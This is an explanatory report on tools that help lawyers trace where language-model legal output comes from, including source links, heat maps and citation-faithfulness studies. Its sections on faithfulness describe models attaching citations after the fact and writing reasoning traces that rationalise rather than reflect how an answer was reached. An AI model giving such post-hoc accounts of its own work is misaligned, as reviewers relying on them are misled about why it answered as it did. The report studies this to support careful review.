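# Visualisation tools for tracing how language models arrive at legal text

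## What does it mean to trace how a model arrived at legal text?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Lawyers and legal publishers use these models to summarise complaints, answer legal questions and review contracts. A reviewer, who may be a lawyer, editor, clerk or judge, still has to check the output before anyone relies on it. Visualisation tools for tracing legal text are displays meant to help the reviewer find out where a statement came from.

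A source link connects a generated statement to a passage said to support it. A heat map shades words in a document more darkly the higher they score under some method of estimating what influenced the model. Other displays list documents from the model's training data, label patterns of activity inside the model, or draw the model's written reasoning as a diagram.

An invented example illustrates the differences. A reviewer gives a model a residential lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give before moving out. The model writes, "The tenant must give 60 days' notice," but clause 14 of the lease requires 30 days.

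### How a model produces a sentence

Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, a set of lecture slides on a standard textbook chapter, uses the opening "Thanks for all the". Given those words, the model computes the probability that the next word is "fish", and it does the same for every other word it could write. Software then picks one word, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

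P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the lease example, suppose that after "The tenant must give" the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "60" and 0.4 to "30", and the software picks "60". The model then continues from text that includes "60", so any explanation it writes is likely to fit the wrong number.

The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, then refine it on narrower data and with feedback on its outputs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model but creates no index linking its sentences to the documents that made them likely, which is a large part of why tracing is hard. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*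 (2025) tells judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and that their output is a prediction of the "most likely combination of words".

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each position in the text has a list of numbers that the model rebuilds layer by layer. To rebuild the list at one position, the model compares that position with itself and the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and blends the information from those positions in those proportions:

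new content at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × (content from position j), with Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

Each aᵢⱼ is an attention weight, a number that sets how much one position draws on another. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, reproduce a figure in which darker shades mark higher weights. At one layer, the word "it" draws heavily on "animal", which makes sense because "it" refers to the animal. In the lease example, a high weight from the position before the number to the words "30 days" would mean only that the model mixed in a lot of information from those words there, though the word "attention" suggests more. A model also computes many sets of weights in each of its many layers, so a single picture can show only a selection or an average.

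A model draws on what training left in its internal numbers and on the text in its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software adds to the prompt before the model starts to write. It searches a collection, such as a database of judgments, and pastes in the passages that best match the question. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version. They cut their documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens, gave the model the five best matches for each question, and told it to end every sentence with the bracketed number of one passage. The model predicts that number in the same way as it predicts every other word, so the procedure does not guarantee that it identifies the passage the model used.

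Some models also write out intermediate steps before or alongside the answer. Researchers usually call this reasoning trace a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each clue to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model works through the clues and several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans and a candle) before settling on the coffee bean. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes reasoning models, which developers trained with reinforcement learning (rewards for good outputs) to write a thinking phase and then an answer, from older models that wrote out steps only when a user asked them to think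 step by step.

The sugar-cube answer also contains a quite fluent, line-by-line explanation, which came after the answer itself. A reviewer who reads only the finished text has no sure way to tell such an explanation from a record of the work that produced the answer.

### Support, cause and stated reasons

A reviewer who asks where the 60 days came from could want to know which document supports the sentence, what caused the model to write it, or what reasons the model gives for it. These questions can have different answers. No document in the file supports 60 days. The cause might be that many leases in the training data have 60-day clauses. The model's stated reasons might mention neither fact and confidently cite clause 14 instead.

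Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the first two of these separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, because researchers studying citations and researchers studying training data had been using "attribution" to mean different things. Corroborative attribution points to a document that supports a statement, whether or not the model used it. Contributive attribution points to the data or text that caused the model to produce the statement.

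Their formal scheme has four parts: a span of output z, a collection of possible sources D, a scoring rule v, and a cutoff α. The attributions are all the pairs of span and source that score high enough:

A = {(z, s) : s in D and v(z, s) ≥ α}

For corroborative attribution, the rule v compares the content of the span with that of the source. It may require that the span's exact words occur in the source, that the span be a fair paraphrase of the source, or that the span follow logically from it. Clause 14 fails all three tests for "60 days". A model lease from another city might pass them all if it were in the collection, so a result of "supported" means little until the reviewer knows what D contained. The scoring also takes no account of the model, so the result would be the same if a different model, or a trainee solicitor, had written the sentence.

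For contributive attribution, v compares the real model with a hypothetical one trained on everything except source s. One version measures how much the probability of the output changes. Worledge and colleagues propose another, which checks whether the meaning changes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without s would answer "at least 3,000 kilometres", then s contributed. If it would give the same distance in metres, s did not. Retraining a large model once for every document is infeasible, so practical methods approximate the comparison.

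The main definition covers only training documents. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues suggest an equivalent for text in the prompt, based on what the model would have written without the source. This is easy to test, since a user can delete clause 14 from the lease and run the question again. If the answer is still 60 days, the clause was not needed to produce that number, though it might still have influenced the first run.

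Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who asks a model to draft a bespoke rental contract. Contributive attribution would help the lawyer see whether the draft borrows wording from contracts made for other states or countries. Corroborative attribution would help the lawyer check that the draft complies with local law, and the sources for that check could come from outside the training data, such as a repository updated more often than the model. This is their argument about what lawyers need, and they did not test it with lawyers.

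Applied to the invented lease, the main kinds of display would give the reviewer roughly the following.

| Display | What the reviewer might see | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | The sentence about 60 days, with a link that opens clause 14, which reads "30 days" | Whether the model used clause 14 at all |
| Heat map over the lease | Dark shading on clause 14, perhaps darkest on "notice" and "30 days" | Why the output was 60 |
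| View of training documents | A ranked list of leases and tenancy guides, several of them with a 60-day period | Whether this lease or the local law requires 60 days |
| View of model internals | Labels on patterns of activity, such as "notice periods" or "residential tenancy" | Whether the labels are accurate, and what the lease requires |
| Diagram of the reasoning trace | Boxes reading "find the notice clause", "tenancies usually need 60 days", "answer: 60 days" | Whether those steps produced the answer |

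The source link is the best of them for catching this particular error, but it works only if the reviewer opens it and reads the clause. The link in the table is a misgrounded citation, meaning the source is real but does not support the statement attached to it. A reviewer in a hurry who sees a link to a clause headed "Notice" could easily approve the sentence.

The cause of the error matters when a reviewer has to decide how far to trust the other forty statements in the same memo, or when someone has to repair the tool. It matters little for the question of notice alone, because the lease settles that, and the tenant is in the same position whether the 60 came from old training data or a misreading. If the model ignored the lease and wrote what leases usually say, its statements about every unusual clause are suspect, including those that look right. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue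 that a developer who finds a document contradicting the output learns that something went wrong but very little about how to fix it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what actually produced the output, is easy to confuse with its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, stress that an explanation can be plausible even when it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with ones people made, or by asking people what they think of the model's highlights, but neither method examines the model's computation.

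Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating plausibility as a goal. They argue that people consult an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer leaves the reader worse off than no explanation. They also mention legal disputes as one use for highlights. A person contesting a decision can argue that the model ignored some relevant words, or that the highlighted words should have led to a different result. Both arguments fail unless the highlights show which words the model actually used.

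Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical case in which the usual technical test of faithfulness is too weak. A system has one component that selects words from a film review and another that judges the review from those words alone. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, decides on that basis, and passes on only the word "disappointed". The second component saw nothing else, so the highlight is faithful by the standard definition, but it hides the reason for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real systems of this design and found that they could predict the systems' decisions at better than chance from the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words. This doesn't prove that the systems used the pattern, only that their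 design didn't rule it out.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer from training and attached the document afterwards because it agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. They report post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations.

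Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control the original lacked. They copied four consecutive words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth based on other web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero, which the setup practically guaranteed, so the four words account for the whole effect.

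These figures do not contradict the 57%, because the models differed and the original experiment counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. That experiment measures how easily a few matching words can move a citation. We can only infer from it that the undisturbed citations also rested on matching words. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, provide some support for this inference by examining the internal values of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran short factual questions with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal values between the two runs to see which of them changed the decision to add a citation. Matching names in the document and the question had a strong influence. If citing depended on having taken the answer from the document, we would expect the model's internal state at the point where it wrote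 the answer to be among the most decisive factors, but it was not. None of these experiments used legal text, and all the models are small or a couple of years old. The risk seems real for legal work, because a lease is full of repeated terms (tenant, notice, days) that this kind of matching would pick up, but none of these studies measured it.

Reasoning traces raise the same problem. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that do part of the model's computation from traces that rationalise an answer after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to think before they answer are generally more faithful than other models, but still not entirely faithful.

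Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much single steps in a model's reasoning contribute to its answer. They cut a trace after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and recorded the share of runs that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it changes that share. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in very similar words. The first check changed nothing, but the second exposed a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result possible given the precision of the measurements.

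The evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems and from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and legal reasoning may behave differently. Still, the result matters for any diagram of a trace, because a box labelled "check clause 14" could stand for the step that determined the answer or for one that had no effect, and a reviewer often can't tell which from the wording.

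### Measuring whether the reviewer's judgement improves

Whether a display helps reviewers is a separate question from how faithful it is, and answering it requires measuring how people perform. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of statements that the reviewer correctly accepts or rejects. For legal work, accuracy alone can be badly misleading, so it must be reported with the error-detection rate, the share of wrong statements that the reviewer rejects. Accepting the model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

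In another invented case, a model produces 100 statements about a set of contracts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The same reviewer goes through them first without a display and then with one, and is assumed to remember nothing from the first pass.

| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Right statements accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong statements accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
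| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 + 12 = 82 | 78 + 6 = 84 |
| Error-detection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Overreliance | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |

If an experiment on highlighted contracts reported only accuracy, a two-point gain would look like a modest success even though the reviewer caught half as many errors. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would score 80%.

The gain also depends on how often the model is wrong. With these acceptance rates, the display raises the reviewer's accuracy by ten points on right statements and lowers it by thirty on wrong ones, so it improves overall accuracy only when fewer than a quarter of the statements are wrong. If half the statements were wrong, the same reviewer's accuracy would fall from about 74% to about 64%. An experimenter can therefore make a display look good or bad by choosing how many errors to plant.

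The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. The display reduces the number of right statements the reviewer sends back from 10 to 2, but raises the number of wrong ones let through from 8 to 14. It therefore does more harm than good if letting a wrong statement through is more than one and a third times as harmful as rechecking a right one. The ratio is surely much higher for a wrong notice period in advice to a tenant.

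The display seems to have made the reviewer more willing to agree, but no worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general willingness to say yes. Its usual measure of ability, d′, is almost the same without the display (1.40) as with it (1.44), but the reviewer accepts 92 statements with the display, up from 78 without it.

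Trust ratings cannot replace these counts. Van Dort and Heuss cite earlier research in which even misleading explanations raised people's trust in a model's output. A reviewer whose trust rose this way, but who got no better at spotting errors, would produce figures much like those in the right-hand column.

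## How do tools link a generated legal statement to its sources?

Tools link a generated legal statement to its sources in up to four steps. They split the model's output into separate claims, find passages that might bear on each claim, test whether each passage supports the claim, and display the two together, so that a reviewer who clicks on "60 days" is taken to clause 14. Some tools skip the test, but their links look the same on screen as links that have been tested.

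### Finding the passage

Splitting a legal sentence into claims matters because it often makes several. Suppose the model had written, "The tenant must give 60 days' notice and gets the deposit back within 21 days." If the sentence ends with a single link to clause 9, and that clause supports only the deposit claim, a reviewer who checks the link may well miss that the notice claim is unsupported. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, define a claim as a minimal factual statement that someone can verify independently against evidence. Splitting can also change the meaning of a sentence. "After a year's residence, the notice period is 60 days" makes a different legal claim without its first four words.

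To find passages, a tool compares the claim, or the user's original question, with the passages in its collection. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, usually giving rare words more weight. Vector search turns each text into a list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares two lists a and b by the angle between them:

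cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Either method should bring up clause 14 for the claim about 60 days, and the reviewer needs that clause because it disproves the claim. Software goes wrong when it treats a close match as proof that the passage supports the claim.

Legal collections make the search harder. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out that the applicable rule varies with the court and the date. A passage with almost the right wording may come from the wrong state, or apply only under a condition that the user's case doesn't meet.

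### Testing the match

The simplest method is to let the model write its own citations, as Khan and Bhuyan did. Software can check that the cited number belongs to a passage in the prompt, which rules out an invented source but not a badly chosen one. In the lease example, the model would probably write "60 days" and cite clause 14, because that clause is the one about notice.

A model with no passages to choose from has to produce citations from memory. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test of 21 models, even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on retrieving and completing case citations. Telling the models to express uncertainty somewhat reduced the number of invented citations they presented confidently, but did not make the citations more accurate.

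Another method counts shared words after the model has finished writing. A simple version is:

overlap = (words in the claim that also occur in the passage) / (words in the claim)

Counting shared words is an unreliable way to check a legal statement against its source. Suppose clause 14 reads, "The tenant must give 30 days' notice before moving out." The claim "The tenant must give 60 days' notice" gets the number of days wrong, but six of its seven words occur in the clause, so it scores 86%. A correct restatement, "A renter has to warn the landlord thirty days ahead", shares only "the" and "days" with the clause and scores 20%. A tool that accepted anything above 50% would therefore approve the wrong sentence and reject the right one. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) likewise criticise ROUGE and BLEU, two standard scores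 for machine-written text that count shared words, for failing to capture paraphrases, synonyms and factual accuracy.

The third method gives the claim and the passage to a second model, which labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Vector search alone can't do this, because two sentences that differ in one number usually get very similar vectors. A competent second model should label "60 days" as contradicted by clause 14.

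| Method | The wrong sentence ("60 days") | The correct restatement ("thirty days") |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the citation | Probably a link to clause 14 | Probably a link to clause 14 |
| Shared words | 6 of 7 words match | 2 of 10 words match |
| Second model judges support | Contradicted, if the second model compares the numbers | Supported |

The second model can only assess the pair it is given, so it would approve a 60-day lease from another city if the search returned one. It can also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues thought automatic checking was unsuitable for their legal questions and graded every answer by hand.

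Das and colleagues tested eight research systems claim by claim, combining two search methods with four models. The systems answered questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and about a French-language civil code. With keyword search and GPT-5, the average GDPR answer contained about 18 claims. On average, 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support, but 20% of the answers had at least one such claim. By their counts, about 50 of some 2,700 claims were unsupported, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 50 claims to find each unsupported one. The weakest systems, built on a small Llama model, had at least one unsupported claim in nearly half their answers on each body of law.

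They also report a narrower rate that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems, this rate is higher than the combined rate for contradicted and unsupported claims. That should be impossible if both rates use the same labels, so the narrower figures are hard to interpret.

### What the reviewer sees

LawCompass, a Chinese legal research system (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relies on citations that the model writes. It searches 220,000 statutory provisions, 100,000 court cases and any documents the user adds, once with the user's question and once with a version that a model has rewritten in legal terms. It then merges the results, sorts them by legal authority, and gives each source a label such as "statute 1" or "document 1". The model is instructed to cite only these labels.

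Clicking a label in the finished answer opens a panel with the source's title, original text, article number or case details, and validity status. For the lease, a reviewer would click "document 1" and read clause 14. LawCompass can also write long reports. One model plans three to five subtasks, others search and summarise, and another combines the summaries. Cheng and colleagues say that the system cross-verifies evidence during this process, but their account of the implementation describes no step that tests whether a cited passage supports its sentence, so the reviewer has to check this.

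Their sample report responds to a user's question about how much compensation a dismissed employee can get. The case references in the abridged report link to a dispute in which an employer argued that it did not have to pay 26,001.87 yuan. The report leaves out how the court ruled, which a lawyer would surely want to know first.

Cheng and colleagues had two people with legal backgrounds rate the top five passages for each of 20 queries. With both searches combined, 79% of the passages were relevant, compared with 76% using the user's question alone. The researchers also asked people to complete three tasks and rate the system. Participants with legal backgrounds rated their trust in the evidence 3.8 out of 5, their lowest rating on any measure, while the others rated it 4.5. The researchers don't report how many people took part, and they didn't test whether anyone noticed a wrong statement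 or a bad citation.

ContraVis (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) is built to find contradictions within a single contract, which an ordinary source link can hide. Suppose clause 31 of the lease, in a part about renewals, contradicts clause 14 by saying that the tenant must give 60 days' notice. A link from "60 days" to clause 31 would look fine, and the reviewer would have no reason to open clause 14.

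The software treats the contract as a network of paragraphs, connecting two if one refers to the other by number or if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. GPT-4.1 receives the paragraphs with their connections and lists possible contradictions. It must quote its evidence word for word from the contract, and the software highlights those words in the text. This is stricter than asking for a clause number, because a made-up quotation would not match anything in the document.

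A reviewer reads the contract in one view while a panel lists the suspected contradictions, each with a category, a short assessment, the conflicting snippets and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Another view shows distant but connected paragraphs side by side. The reviewer can mark each suspected contradiction as true, false, or an exception or refinement, and can ask questions about selected clauses in a chat window. The model assigns the confidence score itself, and Sante and colleagues warn that the score hasn't been calibrated, so a 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

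Sante and colleagues planted five contradictions in each of four contracts of 15 to 55 pages. GPT-4.1 working from the plain text found 8 of the 20, and ContraVis found 15. ContraVis also raised 13 other candidates for a reviewer to examine, compared with 6 for GPT-4.1 on the plain text. Some of these could be real conflicts that were already in the contracts. The test probably favours ContraVis, though, because the researchers generated the planted contradictions from the same kind of paragraph network that ContraVis uses to look for them.

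Three contract lawyers from one Brazilian law firm then tried the interface in sessions of about 30 minutes. They inspected a planted conflict between late fees and bounced-check penalties, explored longer contracts, and discussed why each candidate was right or wrong. All three agreed that the evidence was easy to interpret and that the tool was useful for real contract review. One agreed that they would use it in their own work, one was neutral, and one disagreed, preferring a tool the firm already had. One lawyer noticed that the system sometimes treated a rule and its exception as a contradiction. Sante and colleagues collected useful comments on a prototype but didn't measure how many errors the lawyers caught or missed.

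The prototype by Farzi and colleagues deals with depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial and often run to hundreds of pages. A model first extracts a list of key facts from the transcript, each with page and line numbers. The prototype then compares an AI-written summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. Earlier researchers used such lists to score summarising systems, but Farzi and colleagues show the list to the person correcting the summary.

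The prototype also judges whether each citation is accurate, covers the statement, and is sufficient. In the paper's example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was valued at $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't say that the policy was life insurance. The prototype marks the citation as accurate and covered but insufficient. A reviewer who saw only the first two labels would probably accept the sentence.

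A second screen compares two summaries of the same deposition. It highlights facts found in both in green and facts found in only one in blue or yellow, and it separately lists facts missing from both. Clicking a fact's citation opens the testimony behind it. Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines, but they report no user evaluation, so it is unknown whether the prototype improves a reviewer's accuracy.

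### How links fail

Lawyers still miss invented sources, even though these are the easiest failure to catch because the link leads nowhere. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* describes a bankruptcy motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-grossing American law firms, that contained 42 AI-generated fabrications. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. However, Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases fell in the second and third quarters of the year.

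Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, of which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist and 26% misrepresented real ones. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because a clerk can find out that a case doesn't exist with one search, but someone has to read a real case to see that the filing misrepresents it.

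Checking that a cited source exists catches invented citations but misses misgrounded ones, which cite a real source that does not support the statement. In the English case Cork v Smith, recounted in Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers*, a judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. The firm answered with what looked like a quotation from a real insolvency rule, but the judge looked up the rule and found no such power in it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant American legal databases. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, the tools might give a plausible answer and cite a case that does not support it.

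Magesh and colleagues also count a citation as misgrounded if its source doesn't apply, for instance because it is from the wrong jurisdiction. They object to LexisNexis's promise of "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true only in that the links open real documents. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to Brown v. Board of Education would count as hallucination-free. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it cited a real case by another judge.

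A passage can also fully support a statement and still be out of date. If a later amendment changed the notice period to 45 days, "30 days" would still match clause 14 exactly but would be wrong. Magesh and colleagues found a similar error in Lexis+ AI, which presented a California decision on searching vehicles as good law and cited in support a later case that had overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testing support must take account of the source's jurisdiction, date and status as well as its wording. The validity status in LawCompass's source panel helps with this, as long as someone keeps the database current.

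Links can't reveal omissions, because each link starts from a statement in the answer. If the answer correctly says "30 days" but leaves out clause 15, which requires the notice to be in writing, every link could be correct and the tenant could still send an invalid text message. The missing-facts list that Farzi and colleagues built works in the opposite direction, from the source to the summary, so it can catch such omissions. But a model also writes the list, and if clause 15 is missing from it, the reviewer sees a checklist that only looks complete.

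### Tests of commercial research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of such tools, registering their questions and methods in advance. Between March and May 2024 they put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a narrower tool from Westlaw's parent company, Thomson Reuters. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or time, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. To check the grading, another grader independently marked 48 answers and agreed with the original marks on 85% of them.

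An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third and answered about 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about one in six, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors and gave reviewers more to check. The hallucination rates combine false statements with misgrounded citations, so they don't show how common misgrounded citations were.

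These figures are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the test did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The problem persists with newer products. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but a single brief is little evidence of how often this happens.

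Later tests used different measures. For *VLAIR*, the American evaluation company Vals AI collected answers to about 200 research questions in July 2025 from ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written each one. Accuracy was 80% for ChatGPT and 78% to 81% for the specialist products. For citing relevant and valid sources, the specialist products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. All four products scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

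Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, so the published results include only products whose makers chose to stay in. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer. The results show that some products can do well on single questions, but they may well overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

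*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane and Ouyang, 2026) tested how accurately AI tools survey statutes across American jurisdictions. Westlaw AI was accurate 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, both below the 70% that earlier researchers got from a standard retrieval system on yes-or-no questions. A custom tool scored 83%. Afane and Ouyang found that many of the custom tool's apparent errors were provisions that government attorneys had left out of the answer key. Correcting for these omissions raised its score to 92%.

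The most recent test covers models with search tools rather than commercial products. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 413 open-ended questions about American law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of them fully correctly. Full correctness is a demanding standard, since one missing authority or stale citation can make an answer unusable. The 2025 and 2026 tests can't be compared directly with the 2024 rates because they use different questions, products and scoring, so they don't show whether misgrounded citations have become rarer since Magesh and colleagues counted them. All of these tests grade the tools' answers. Separate experiments examine whether people catch errors when they have the source passages in front of them.

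### A correct link and an unknown cause

Suppose the model had answered "30 days" and linked the sentence to clause 14. The reviewer could approve it, but the model could have learned this common notice period in training and attached the clause afterwards, as in the Berlin example. Counting shared words or asking a second model would not reveal whether this had happened.

The reviewer could change the clause to 45 days instead of deleting it, then ask again. If the answer stayed at 30, the original link was correct but the answer didn't depend on the number in the clause. Magesh and colleagues describe how this could happen with real law. A model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about a special one, and may apply the general rule even when the search has put the special one in its prompt.

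ContraVis comes a little closer to showing what caused a generated statement, because its paragraph network shows the reviewer the same connections that the software gave to GPT-4.1. This narrows down what the model could have read. It doesn't show which of those paragraphs affected the output, or whether the model relied on something it learned in training, which a link to the contract cannot show.

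## What does a heat map over a legal document show?

The shading in a heat map over a legal document may show the model's attention weights, an estimate of how sensitive the output is to each word, or how much the output changes when software deletes a passage. In the lease example, these methods could highlight different clauses for the same answer, and the heat maps would still look much alike. A reviewer therefore has to know which calculation produced the shading before interpreting it.

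### From attention weights to shading

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, published a recipe for an attention heat map. They work for Thomson Reuters, whose editors write short summaries of the allegations in new court cases, and they had trained a summarising model on 800,000 cases with editors' summaries. Each time this model writes a word, it computes one attention weight for every word of the court document. The weights form a table with a row for each summary word and a column for each source word. The software averages each column, smooths the averages over a window of five words, and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

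shadeⱼ = (sⱼ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The result sets the opacity of blue shading over word j.

Here is a small invented case, without the smoothing. The model writes "tenant" and "60" while drawing on four words of clause 14.

| | "tenant" | "30" | "days'" | "notice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights while writing "tenant" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weights while writing "60" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
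| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shade after rescaling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The map shows "tenant" and "30" equally dark. It would look the same if the two rows of weights were swapped, so a reviewer can't use it to see which output word drew on which source word. To find where "60" came from, a reviewer needs the row for "60" alone, which makes up only 1% of the average in a 100-word summary.

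Rescaling causes a different problem because it gives almost every document a darkest word, whose shade doesn't show how strongly the model drew on it. If the averages were 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the model would have drawn on all four words almost equally, but the shades would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In a document of 4,800 words, an even spread would give each word a weight of about 0.0002, and a word with a slightly higher weight than the rest would still get the darkest blue.

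Smoothing makes the map easier to read because it shades phrases rather than scattered words, but it also blurs the evidence. Suppose "30" has an average weight of 0.5 and the words around it have almost none. A five-word window centred on each word gives every word in "must give 30 days' notice" a smoothed weight of about 0.1, and rescaling can then turn all five fully dark.

Norkute and colleagues had attention weights for only the first 4,800 words of each document and set the scores for the rest to 0. They considered this enough because allegations usually come early. But the court documents ran from 10 to 100 pages, and at 300 words a page the shading would stop after page 16. An unshaded paragraph on page 40 would look the same as a low-scoring one on page 5, even though it had no attention weights.

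Their model did give attention a more direct role than most models do. It was a pointer-generator network, which can write a word from its own vocabulary or copy one from the source:

P(word) = g × P(word from vocabulary) + (1 − g) × (total attention weight on that word in the source)

When g is low, a high weight on "30" directly raises the probability that the model writes "30". General-purpose language models have no such copying step, so the same shading over their input would be less directly related to the output.

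### Many layers and many heads

A transformer has many parts called heads, and each produces its own table of attention weights. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected 720 of these tables from a single call to a code-writing model with 3 billion parameters, and 1,920 from one with 15 billion. The reviewer usually can't see which tables a heat map shows or averages.

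The scale matters too, since a few tokens tend to receive most of the weight in a head. Suppose the opening token of the prompt has a weight of 0.9, "30" has 0.01 and "tenant" has 0.001. Under the recipe above, "30" gets 1% of full shading and is almost invisible. If the software takes logarithms before rescaling, "30" gets 34%. Katzy and colleagues had to take logarithms before they could train a separate network to recognise patterns in the weights.

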